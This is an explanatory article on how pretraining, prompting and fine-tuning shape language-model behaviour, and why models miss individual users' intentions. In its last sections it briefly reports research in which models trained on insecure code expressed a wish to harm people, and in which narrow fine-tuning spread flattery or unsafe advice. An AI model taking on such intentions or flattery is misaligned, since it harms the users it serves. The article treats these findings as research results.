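# Why pretrained language models miss what individual users want, and what control fine-tuning can give

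## What a pretrained language model is and how its behaviour can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are common sequences of characters, many of them whole words and others fragments of words. To write a paragraph, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. What the network learns in training is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers (usually billions of them) that turn the input into a prediction.

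Developers build most language models in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the weights to a very large and varied collection of text, which gives a pretrained model, or base model. In fine-tuning, they train it further on smaller, chosen data or on a reward, most often so that it answers requests as an assistant; the result is an instruction-tuned model. The person who later uses the model usually takes part in neither stage. Someone who pastes in a complaint to a landlord and types "make this letter firmer but no longer" has in mind a degree of firmness, a maximum length, and probably a few sentences that should stay exactly as they are, but the request includes only some of this. Researchers who work on controlling language models study how much of what the user wants a model can deliver, and how far fine-tuning helps.

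### Next-token prediction

Most of the pretraining text comes from the web. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, put typical training sets at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. A large share comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. The archive includes blogs, Wikipedia, eBay and fan wikis, and nearly half of the pages it collects in a month are usually in English.

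Pretraining turns this text into a prediction exercise. At each position in a document the model outputs its probabilities, and the training software compares them with the token that really came next. The penalty for bad predictions is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the loss as a sum over tokens; dividing by T gives the average per token.

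Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Please reply by Friday", with one token per word and the first word given. In this invented example, the model gives "reply" a probability of 5% after "Please", "by" 20% after "Please reply", and "Friday" 25% after "Please reply by". The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three penalties are 3.00, 1.61 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 2.00. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the text more probable. If the probability of "Friday" rose to 50%, the loss would fall to 1.77.

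Across the whole collection, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "Friday" follows "Please reply by" a quarter of the time, and words such as "Monday" or "email" follow it the rest of the time, the best probability for "Friday" is 25%. Minimising the loss therefore trains the model to copy how people write, in the proportions in which they write it.

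The formula contains only tokens and weights, with no term for whether a user wanted the continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) starts from the same observation, that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

The pretrained version of GPT-3 may continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the line came from an exam paper, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Lambert gave a much stronger base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. An instruction-tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, answered the same prompt in two sentences.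 Both base models did what they were trained to do, because exam papers and scraped pages do read like that and the loss measures only how well a model predicts such text. A base model given the landlord letter and the request to make it firmer might well continue with a second editing request, as on a worksheet.

### Ways to change what the model does

People can change a model's behaviour by altering its input text, its weights, or the internal states (activations) it computes while processing that text.

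| Method | What it alters | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input text | While the text stays within the model's context window |
| System prompt | The start of the input text | One conversation, unless the software inserts it again in the next |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Preference training | The weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
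| Adapter | A small set of added weights | While the adapter stays attached |
| Activation steering | Internal states during a run | While the software keeps applying it |

A prompt can contain an instruction, worked examples, or both. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested such prompts on GPT-3 without changing its weights. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the model scored 64.3% with an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples added. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text it could take in at once. (Stoltz and colleagues give 60,000 to a million tokens for later models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.) Researchers call this in-context learning, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the parameters do not change and that the examples can be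 viewed as activating knowledge from pretraining. Our letter-writer could paste in two earlier letters as examples, each in a mild and a firm version of equal length.

The system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. The user normally never sees it. It might give the date or correct a recurring fault in the model's responses. A company that sells a letter-writing tool could use it to say "never exceed the length of the original". Lambert explains that code called a chat template labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and joins the messages into one sequence of tokens. The network therefore receives the developer's rule in the same sequence as the user's letter, and only the labels and training on labelled conversations make it treat the rule differently from other text.

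Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of requests paired with good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually mask the request so that only the answer's tokens count. They also update the model's weights in smaller steps. Lambert reports that OLMo 2, an open model, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning. In our case, one training example would contain a mild letter, the request, and a single firm rewrite of the right length, and training would make each token of that rewrite more probable. According to CSET, the standard version of supervised fine-tuning offers no way to train a model away from especially bad outputs.

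Preference training starts from judgements of which of two answers is better, and it adjusts the model at the level of whole answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores an answer by how much the contractors would like it. They then used reinforcement learning to tune GPT-3 to score well. Other forms, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model. A newer, related method uses rewards that software can check, such as whether a sum is correct. The landlord letter fits neither method neatly, because a program can count its words but a person has to judge whether it is firm.

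All this fine-tuning is small compared with pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of base training and 9 days of fine-tuning. Even the 9 days overstate the size of the fine-tuning, because the team ran each of its stages several times to find good settings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked answers, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) regard it as a weakness in itself that control is left to the last 1% of training tokens or to the moment of use. Still, a small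 amount of data can have a large effect. Contractors preferred the output of Ouyang and colleagues' fine-tuned model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that are trained while the model's original weights stay fixed. An operator can attach, remove or swap adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Both supervised and reward-based training can use adapters.

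Activation steering adds a vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to a model's internal states while it runs, and needs no new weights. One way to get a vector for firmness would be to run many firm and many mild letters through the network, average the states for each group and subtract the mild average from the firm one. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several steering methods with prompting on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Another model graded the results from 0 to 4 for the wanted trait, for following the instruction and for fluency. On Gemma-2-9B, prompts with three examples averaged 3.12 and the best steering method 2.56. The gap was widest for very specific targets, such as including a given word, where the subtraction method scored 0.07 and prompting around 3. The other two models showed the same pattern, which matters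 more than the exact scores because these are small models from 2024.

Developers can also filter the pretraining data before training the model, or use separate software to screen prompts and outputs without changing the finished model.

### What people expect of control

Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, described the techniques of the time as "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". A technique precise enough for the person with the letter would have to meet six expectations.

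1. The model follows the request. The letter comes back firmer, and it comes back as a letter, without a lecture on tenancy law. Fine-tuning has its clearest success here: Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter fine-tuned model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Those are judgements of general quality by people whom the developer had picked and instructed, which is some distance from one user's opinion of one letter.

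2. It moves by the right amount. "Firmer" could mean dropping an apology or threatening to sue. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, call too much or too little change in the requested direction miscalibration. Part of the trouble lies in the wording of requests. In their own rewriting tests, which put each property of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, "slightly" stood for any change below 0.2 and "much" for any above 0.5, and they accept that a model may read such words differently.

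3. It leaves everything else alone. Our user mentioned length but not the dates, the vocabulary or the reading level, and presumably wants those kept. A change that nobody requested is a side effect, and Chang and colleagues count it together with miscalibration in the steering error, the distance between the output that the user asked for and the one that came back. Training can have unwanted effects on a larger scale. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), fine-tuning on a narrow domain can carry unsafe advice or excessive flattery over into a different one, which is a case of spillover.

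4. It keeps to the request over a long conversation. If the user comes back twenty messages later with a new paragraph, the limit on length should still hold. Stoltz and colleagues describe why it may not: as the text grows, recent tokens tend to dominate and earlier instructions have a weaker influence on the output, even though they are still in the context window.

5. It reaches unusual goals as well as common ones. Chang and colleagues observe that people often ask for text that is "more formal and longer" and rarely for text that is "more formal but shorter". A test built from ordinary chat logs will therefore say little about the rare combination, so they sample goals evenly. Their word for success across the whole range is steerability. "Firmer but no longer" is probably on the rare side too, if firm letters tend to spell out more grievances.

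6. The change stays with the user who asked. A prompt meets this condition almost automatically, as other users never receive it. Weights are another matter. If a company fine-tuned its only model on one customer's taste, everybody would get firmer letters, and giving each customer an adapter would mean training and storing thousands of them. A developer might instead try to tie the trained behaviour to a particular system prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a direct test of that idea: fine-tune a model under one system message, for instance on answers that always contain the word "Goblin", and then look for the behaviour under other messages.

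It is hard to change a model's behaviour in a way that lasts and affects only one user. An instruction in a prompt stays private but can lose its effect as the chat grows. A change to shared weights remains in place however long the chat gets, but it applies to every user, and the behaviour it produces may still not last. Castillo and colleagues point to long conversations and long inputs that cause a model to depart from its fine-tuned behaviour.

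## Why a pretrained model misses what a particular user wants

A pretrained model's only information about who is writing, and why, is the text in its context window. It predicts what comes next based on the kind of document that text seems to come from. Even a model that predicts very well will therefore continue one person's request in the way that is typical of many documents with similar wording.

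### A prediction as a mixture of sources

Castillo and colleagues write the prediction as a weighted average over the kinds of text in the training collection:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_f p(x \mid c, f)\, p(f \mid c)$$

Here c is the context, x is what comes next, and f is the kind of source or author. The weight p(f | c) is the probability that context c comes from source f, and p(x | c, f) is the probability that this source would continue it with x. The paper's example has two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. The training documents have no source labels, so the model has to infer the source from the words, and a few Reddit-like sentences could put it in a "Reddit mode". Whoever writes the context therefore controls the weights p(f | c), and in a real chat that includes the author of any email or web page the user pastes in.

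Suppose a tenant types "How much notice does a landlord have to give before a visit?" and wants a short, direct answer. The question could come from three kinds of page.

| Source | Chance of a short direct answer | Weight, bare question | Contribution | Weight, better prompt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice forum | 20% | 0.50 | 10.0% | 0.90 | 18.0% |
| Exam paper | 5% | 0.30 | 1.5% | 0.05 | 0.25% |
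| Magazine article | 10% | 0.20 | 2.0% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Total | | 1.00 | 13.5% | 1.00 | 18.75% |

In the exam paper, the line is usually followed by the next question. In the article, it is the heading for 900 words on tenants' rights, and in the forum, members mostly tell stories about their own landlords. A pretrained model given the question alone therefore gives a short, direct answer 13.5% of the time.

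The tenant can make the short answer more likely by making her question look more like a forum post. Each source's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability of the added words in that source. To get from the first set of weights to the second, the added words have to be 10.8 times as probable in a forum post as in an exam paper, and 7.2 times as probable as in an article. A phrase like "thanks in advance" could plausibly meet both conditions. With the second set of weights, the model gives the short answer 18.75% of the time. But if she numbers her questions and the weights move to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the figure drops to 8.5%, although she still wants the same thing.

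No set of weights can give her a short answer more than 20% of the time, because the weights add up to one, which makes the total an average of the three chances, and an average cannot exceed the largest. Fine-tuning can change the chances themselves. If it raised the forum's figure from 20% to 60%, the bare question would get a short answer 33.5% of the time, and the better prompt would get one 54.75% of the time.

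The ceiling is less firm than it looks, because it assumes a fixed list of sources and a prompt that changes only the weight on each source. The context c also affects what each source writes, through p(x | c, f). For example, someone who posts "one-line answers only, please" gets shorter replies from the same forum. We could also divide the forum into smaller sources. If a tenth of its regulars nearly always reply in one line, a prompt that singled them out could go far above 20%. Prompting is then limited by how well the most favourable kind of text in the training collection suits the user, and by whether any wording picks it out. On this account, if hardly anyone in the collection writes the way the user wants, prompting will do little and somebody has to train the model.

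### Evidence that models behave like mixtures

For the training text, the equation is just a rule of probability. Whether a trained network behaves as if it kept such weights is an empirical question, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested it on persona prompts. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a character, such as a narcissist, answering yes-or-no questions, and measured how probable it was that the next answer would fit the character. Their model compares one source f with everything else, f′:

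$$\log\frac{p(f \mid c)}{p(f' \mid c)} = \log\frac{p(f)}{p(f')} + \log\frac{p(c \mid f)}{p(c \mid f')}$$

The first term on the right is how strongly the network leans towards the character before any examples. The second is the evidence in the context, which grows with each example, but less than proportionally. When log odds rise steadily, the probability follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The network's answers followed such a curve, and the fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results left out of the fit. Activation steering changes the first term, so a steered model needs fewer examples to reach the steep part of the curve.

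This is good evidence that context shifts weights. It is weaker evidence about how far context can shift them, because the team deliberately chose behaviours that they expected examples to bring close to 100%. The tests also asked modestly sized instruction-tuned models to choose between two or three fixed answers, which is much simpler than rewriting a letter.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) apply the same equation to base models in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. Their f is the writer's emotions, beliefs and goals, which the training data does not record. They gave base models the start of a real conversation and compared the next message with what people had written, using MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when two collections of text have similar distributions. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of Reddit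 threads and chatbot conversations, and their instruction-tuned versions scored markedly lower.

That is an excellent result for simulating a population, but it nearly describes the problem for a single user. MAUVE compares the overall distribution of a model's outputs with that of human writing, so a model could score a perfect 1 and still give each user something like a random draw from what people in such a conversation might write. A model that matches the population can miss what a particular user wants in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

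### The model continues the request

*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published by OpenAI in January 2022, includes GPT-3's response to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced more requests like it, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6-year-old. The fine-tuned version began its answer by saying that people had gone to the moon.

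The model had put most of the mixture's weight on sources that contain lists of such requests, perhaps worksheets or collections of writing prompts. Ouyang and colleagues observe that bigger models are not inherently better at following a user's intent. The mixture account suggests this is because a bigger model estimates the proportions in the text more accurately. If this line is most likely to come from a list of requests, a more accurate estimate will still favor that source.

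The traditional workaround is to write the beginning of a document that the answer would naturally continue. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, gives the example "The translation of 'cat' in French is". He wrote at the time that base models did not support prompting by plain instruction. But the user has to know what sort of document would contain the answer, which is easy for a French noun and harder for the landlord letter. For the letter, the user would have to invent something like a page from a writing guide, with a mild letter, a heading for a firmer version of equal length, and then a blank.

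Putting examples in the prompt achieves only part of what fine-tuning does. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3 prompted this way usually did worse than its fine-tuned version.

### A few stated traits fit many people

A user can tell the model that she is a nurse in Leeds who rents and hates confrontation. The model then gives more weight to authors like her, but many different people fit that description. Kang and colleagues say that any short list of traits "massively underspecifies an individual". They point out that two simulations from the same description can differ, so the nurse may have two children in one run and none in the other. They do not count this as an error, because each run has sampled a different person who fits the description. To keep the later text consistent, someone has to add each new trait to the context as it comes up, or supply a long life story at the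 start.

The same arithmetic applies to what the nurse wants done with her letter. Suppose ten yes-or-no choices matter to her, such as whether to keep the apology, mention the broken boiler, set a deadline or use the landlord's first name. If her request settles two of them, 256 combinations of the other eight remain. Some combinations are more likely than others, so a model that favours the typical one will often get several of the eight choices right, but rarely all of them.

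Research on simulated survey answers gives some idea of how much a description of a person helps a model predict their answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compares simulated with real answers after subtracting the average answer to each question, which leaves only the differences between people. A demographic profile recovered 2.2 percentage points of the variance among real respondents, and a full persona recovered 4.4 in the main setup. More capable models did no better with the full persona, as GPT-5 recovered 2.2 points and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8.

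*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which used a US health and nutrition survey, reports that people with identical demographic profiles "appear indistinguishable" to the model. It explains that the profile leaves out details such as cooking skills and food preferences, and that people also vary from day to day with their mood and work schedule. A longer description could help with the missing details but not with the daily variation. The models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are instruction-tuned, so training a model to follow requests evidently does not supply the missing facts about the person making them. Surveys are an imperfect stand-in for writing tasks, though, since a user can see a draft and object to it, which a survey respondent cannot do.

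### Traits that occur together move together

Asking for one property also makes the model more likely to produce whatever tends to accompany it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's predictions for a letter to a landlord are a weighted mix of two sources. Solicitors' letters are firm and average 450 words, while private letters are mild and average 200. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the expected length is 250 words. If the user asks for a "firmer" letter, the weights move to 0.6 and 0.4, and the expected length rises to 350 words although nobody mentioned length. If the user then adds "but no longer", the weights shift back towards private letters and the text becomes milder again. The user needs a third source, letters that are both firm and short. If such letters are rare in the training text, that source starts with a small weight, and the prompt has to provide a lot of evidence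 for it.

Models can also exaggerate these links. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated respondents with real ones from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation among real people and, in the worst case, 67% in the models' answers. If a user mentions her political views, such a model may infer her other opinions from them. Changing a model's internal states directly can also have unintended effects. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model towards sadness also affected its representation of anger.

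Kang and colleagues blame fine-tuning for much of the stereotyping in simulated people. They may be right, since researchers usually simulate people by prompting a fine-tuned assistant to play a role. But they also concede that personality traits correlate more strongly in simulated people than in real people, and they attribute this to the training data. To get such a correlation right, a model has to learn how a way of writing goes together with two different self-descriptions at once, and there are so many such combinations that the text contains few examples of each. If this explanation is right, the exaggerated correlations come partly from pretraining, so base models would have the problem too.

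### Some goals never reach the text

The weights depend only on c, so a goal cannot affect the output unless the context contains some evidence of it. Our letter-writer may want the tone her aunt uses with plumbers. She would recognise it in a draft but cannot describe it, so she types "firmer", and that word is all the model receives about the tone she wants.

A request's wording often implies more than the user states. A model trained on millions of authors can learn that a hurried message tends to come from someone who wants a quick answer, and the mixture account allows for this because f can include an author's goals. But the model can't use wording to distinguish two people with different goals who would type the same words. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Axios, for *An AI to follow instructions*, that AI would increasingly need to follow its operators'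 intentions, "stated and unstated". People also leave out things they could easily say. In the travel-planning dialogues that Kang and colleagues examined, human users voiced on average only about one of their assigned preferences per message.

Better prompting advice helps little with the aunt's tone, because the user does not know what to write in the prompt. Examples help if she has some. Otherwise the model has to get the information by asking her a question or seeing her reaction to a draft, and a base model has not been trained to ask.

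### Base models that already follow instructions

Some base models are losing the first of these faults, the tendency to continue a request rather than answer it, because developers have changed the pretraining data. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. This text can include requests with their answers. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) counts mid-training as part of pretraining, so a base model may already have read many such examples. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models include such data, and *OctoThinker* (2025) calls the practice increasingly common.

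*OctoThinker* tested mixtures with only 1% instruction data, and the models trained on them did better in later reinforcement learning than models trained without it. The mixture equation shows how so little text could matter. If 1% of the training text consists of requests followed by answers, and a bare request is 100 times as probable there as in the other 99%, then that 1% gets about half of the weight when the model sees a bare request.

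In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer 100% of the time when given the question alone. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate, and the team called it a "nearly pure base model". Both DeepSeek-V3-Base and the Llama model tried to answer more often when the question was inside a template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant.

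The same template reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five maths benchmarks to 0.0%, from 38.2% with the bare question. With four worked examples before the question, the model averaged 23.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. A bare question would then look like the start of such a text, and the template would not. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) offers a similar explanation for the Qwen2.5 family. It cites Alibaba's technical report, which lists question-answer pairs written by earlier instruction-tuned models as part of the pretraining text. In the paper's own experiments, the Llama 3 base models were too inconsistent for the kind of training that worked on Qwen2.5. Both papers present the link as a hypothesis. It fits the results well, but outsiders cannot test it by retraining Qwen2.5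 without the question-answer text.

Two papers from 2026 go further in adding instruction data to pretraining. *FineInstructions* converted ordinary web documents into instructions with answers, about three per document, and pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on them, using up to about 300 billion tokens. *UltraBERT* describes a different type of network, which fills in missing words, with instruction data as 2.5% of its training mixture. Without fine-tuning, it recognised multiple-choice questions and followed instructions "to some extent".

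Ordinary web text does not seem to have the same effect. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on web pages in date order and saved a copy after each year's pages from 2013 to 2024. They tested the copies on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether the output follows instructions such as a length limit or a required keyword. Before fine-tuning, the 2013–2020 copies fully satisfied 17.1% of the prompts on average, and the 2021–2024 copies satisfied 15.4%. The later copies did slightly worse even though they were trained on more text and newer text. Only the last two years come after the release of ChatGPT, so this is a limited test of whether chatbot conversations posted online teach a model to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions also scored low, at 20.1% and 23.1%, but these are small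 models trained only on web pages before fine-tuning.

Not all developers have adopted the practice. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that its foundation model had not learned basic skills like answering questions, and that two fine-tuned versions were released partly so that people could get a feel for it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which compares base models of up to about 7 billion parameters from the past year, still holds that a fair test of them must not require instruction following. So "base model" now covers both systems that answer almost any question and systems that need the question placed in a carefully built document. A result for one may not hold for another, and whether fine-tuning taught a model to follow requests depends on what its pretraining text already contained.

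Instruction data in pretraining does much less to address the other three causes. It adds a source in which requests are followed by answers, and the model gives that source a large weight whenever a request appears. A base model trained on this data would probably rewrite the landlord letter instead of adding a second exercise below it, but the rewrite would be as firm and as long as the rewrites in its training examples tend to be.

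## First view: the behaviour is already in the model and only has to be selected

To predict what solicitors, advice columnists and angry tenants write, a model has to learn how each of them writes. At least one of the many writers it learns from would probably make the landlord letter firmer without making it longer. On the first view of control, the model has therefore already learned the behaviour the user wants during pretraining, and a good prompt or a little fine-tuning only has to select the right kind of writer.

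The view explains why fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour so much with so little data. When the tenant added "thanks in advance" to her question, the model became more likely to continue the text as a forum post and less likely to continue it as an exam paper. On this account, fine-tuning makes the same kind of change and stores it in the model. If that is right, controlling the model takes little effort, and users can do much of it without the developer's help.

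### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, which the paper uses to mean turning the model into an assistant, then teaches it which of the many formats it knows to use with people. In the mixture equation, fine-tuning changes the weight on each source, p(f | c), and mostly doesn't change what each source would write. A small number of examples should then be enough.

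The team tested this on LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples and no preference training. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 answers and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

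Crowd workers then compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's answers and rated 25 as excellent, 19 as acceptable and 6 as failures.

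The 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. The team also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they report that the writers of these prompts had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts. The result is still striking for 1,000 training examples. LIMA failed only 4 of 20 prompts that resembled nothing in its training set. But the result shows a developer selecting one voice for everybody. Zhou and colleagues aimed for a uniform tone and did not test whether a user could get a different one.

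Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version token by token. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 questions, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

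This is good evidence that the two models share their knowledge. But it understates how differently they behave, because the base model was always continuing the tuned model's text. On its own, it might have repeated the question or invented another one, both habits of base models that the paper lists. The share of changed tokens is also a poor guide to how much a reader would notice. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, which is enough to change the opening of a letter about a broken boiler from "I must insist" to "I was wondering whether" while leaving nearly everything else the same.

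Lin and colleagues then replaced fine-tuning with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every question, containing a general description of an assistant and three worked examples. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, and its official instruction-tuned version averaged 4.44. For the much larger Llama-2-70B, the scores were 4.74 and 4.67. Only the weaker Llama-2-7B did worse with the prompt than with fine-tuning, at 4.33 against 4.47. With only a plain template around the question, it scored 2.90.

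Ouyang and colleagues found prompting clearly worse than fine-tuning on GPT-3, so base models or prompts had since improved, probably both. Lin and colleagues wrote their examples in ChatGPT's style, with a warm restatement of the question, a numbered list and a closing summary. Graders from the same model family may well have favoured that style, although their scores agreed with human comparisons 87.8% of the time. Lin and colleagues concede that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

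In principle, URIAL offers an individual user more than LIMA does, because anyone who can run a base model can replace the three examples. Our letter-writer could use three of her aunt's letters to plumbers. But the paper's tests measure how good an assistant the prompt produces, not how closely a base model would match the aunt's writing.

### How much of fine-tuning is selection

General questions favour the hypothesis, because style counts for a lot in the answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested harder tasks. It fine-tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school maths problems or questions that take several steps of reasoning. The task-specific examples gave far better results. A defender of the first view could reply that these examples also select something already in the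 model, a writer who works through problems carefully, but training on a general assistant style had not selected that writer.

A few months later, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what a model had learned from fine-tuning and added only that part to the base model. This was enough to make the base model safe and to remove toxic language, but it still fell short of the fully tuned model on maths problems and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The first view therefore looks about right for tone and refusals but incomplete for solving problems.

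These tests share a difficulty, which is that "superficial" had no agreed meaning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supplies one. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. With access to a model M, this can be written as

$$C(T, \delta \mid M) = \min\{\,|P| : P \text{ with access to } M \text{ scores at least } \delta \text{ on task } T\,\}$$

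Here T is the task, δ is the target score and |P| is the length of program P. In these terms, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes C drastically smaller for many tasks. Prompts, small training sets and small changes to the weights are all ways of writing a short program.

The researchers estimated C for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, with three models. Programs of a few kilobytes could adapt a pretrained model to perform well. They also compared copies of models saved at different stages of training. After pretraining alone, strong performance was possible but often required a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, whereas after fine-tuning, less than a kilobyte could be enough.

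A kilobyte is roughly 170 words of English, which a person can type into a prompt. URIAL's 671 words come to about 4 kilobytes. A megabyte is around 170,000 words, longer than most novels. So a behaviour can be "in" a pretrained model, in the sense that eliciting it takes far less information than building it from nothing, and still require a longer prompt than a user could write. Fine-tuning then matters a great deal even if it adds no new ability, because it shortens the instructions someone must give.

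For each of the three tasks, many people want the same thing, and a score can measure whether they got it. Writing in the tone of one woman's aunt is a different kind of task. No developer has fine-tuned a model to make that tone easy to ask for, and fine-tuning that shortens the instructions needed for translation may not do the same for the aunt's tone.

### The assistant as one character among many

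The most developed recent version of the first view comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that fine-tuning selects and refines one called the Assistant. In this account, chatbot users mainly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers with the idea.

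In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, each training example serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a developer trains the model to give answer y to input x. The model then shifts towards the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted y, which amounts to Bayes' rule:

$$p(a \mid x, y) \propto p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a)$$

Here *a* is one hypothesis about the Assistant's character. In an invented example, a model gives 90% probability to a considerate Assistant and 10% to a brusque one. The developer trains it on a very curt letter, which the considerate Assistant would write 10% of the time and the brusque one 60%. If training followed Bayes' rule exactly, the brusque Assistant's probability would rise to 40% after one such letter and 80% after two. The model would then be curt on other topics too, such as recipes. It would still give some probability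 to each character, so the prompt and the conversation could shift the balance further.

Several findings fit this account. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States had 38 states. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people. This effect disappeared when researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request is not evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues also cite work that found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base versions of the models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

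Other behaviour fits this view less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying and failing to simulate a consistent character. They may be right, but if any strange answer can be explained as a failed simulation, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory.

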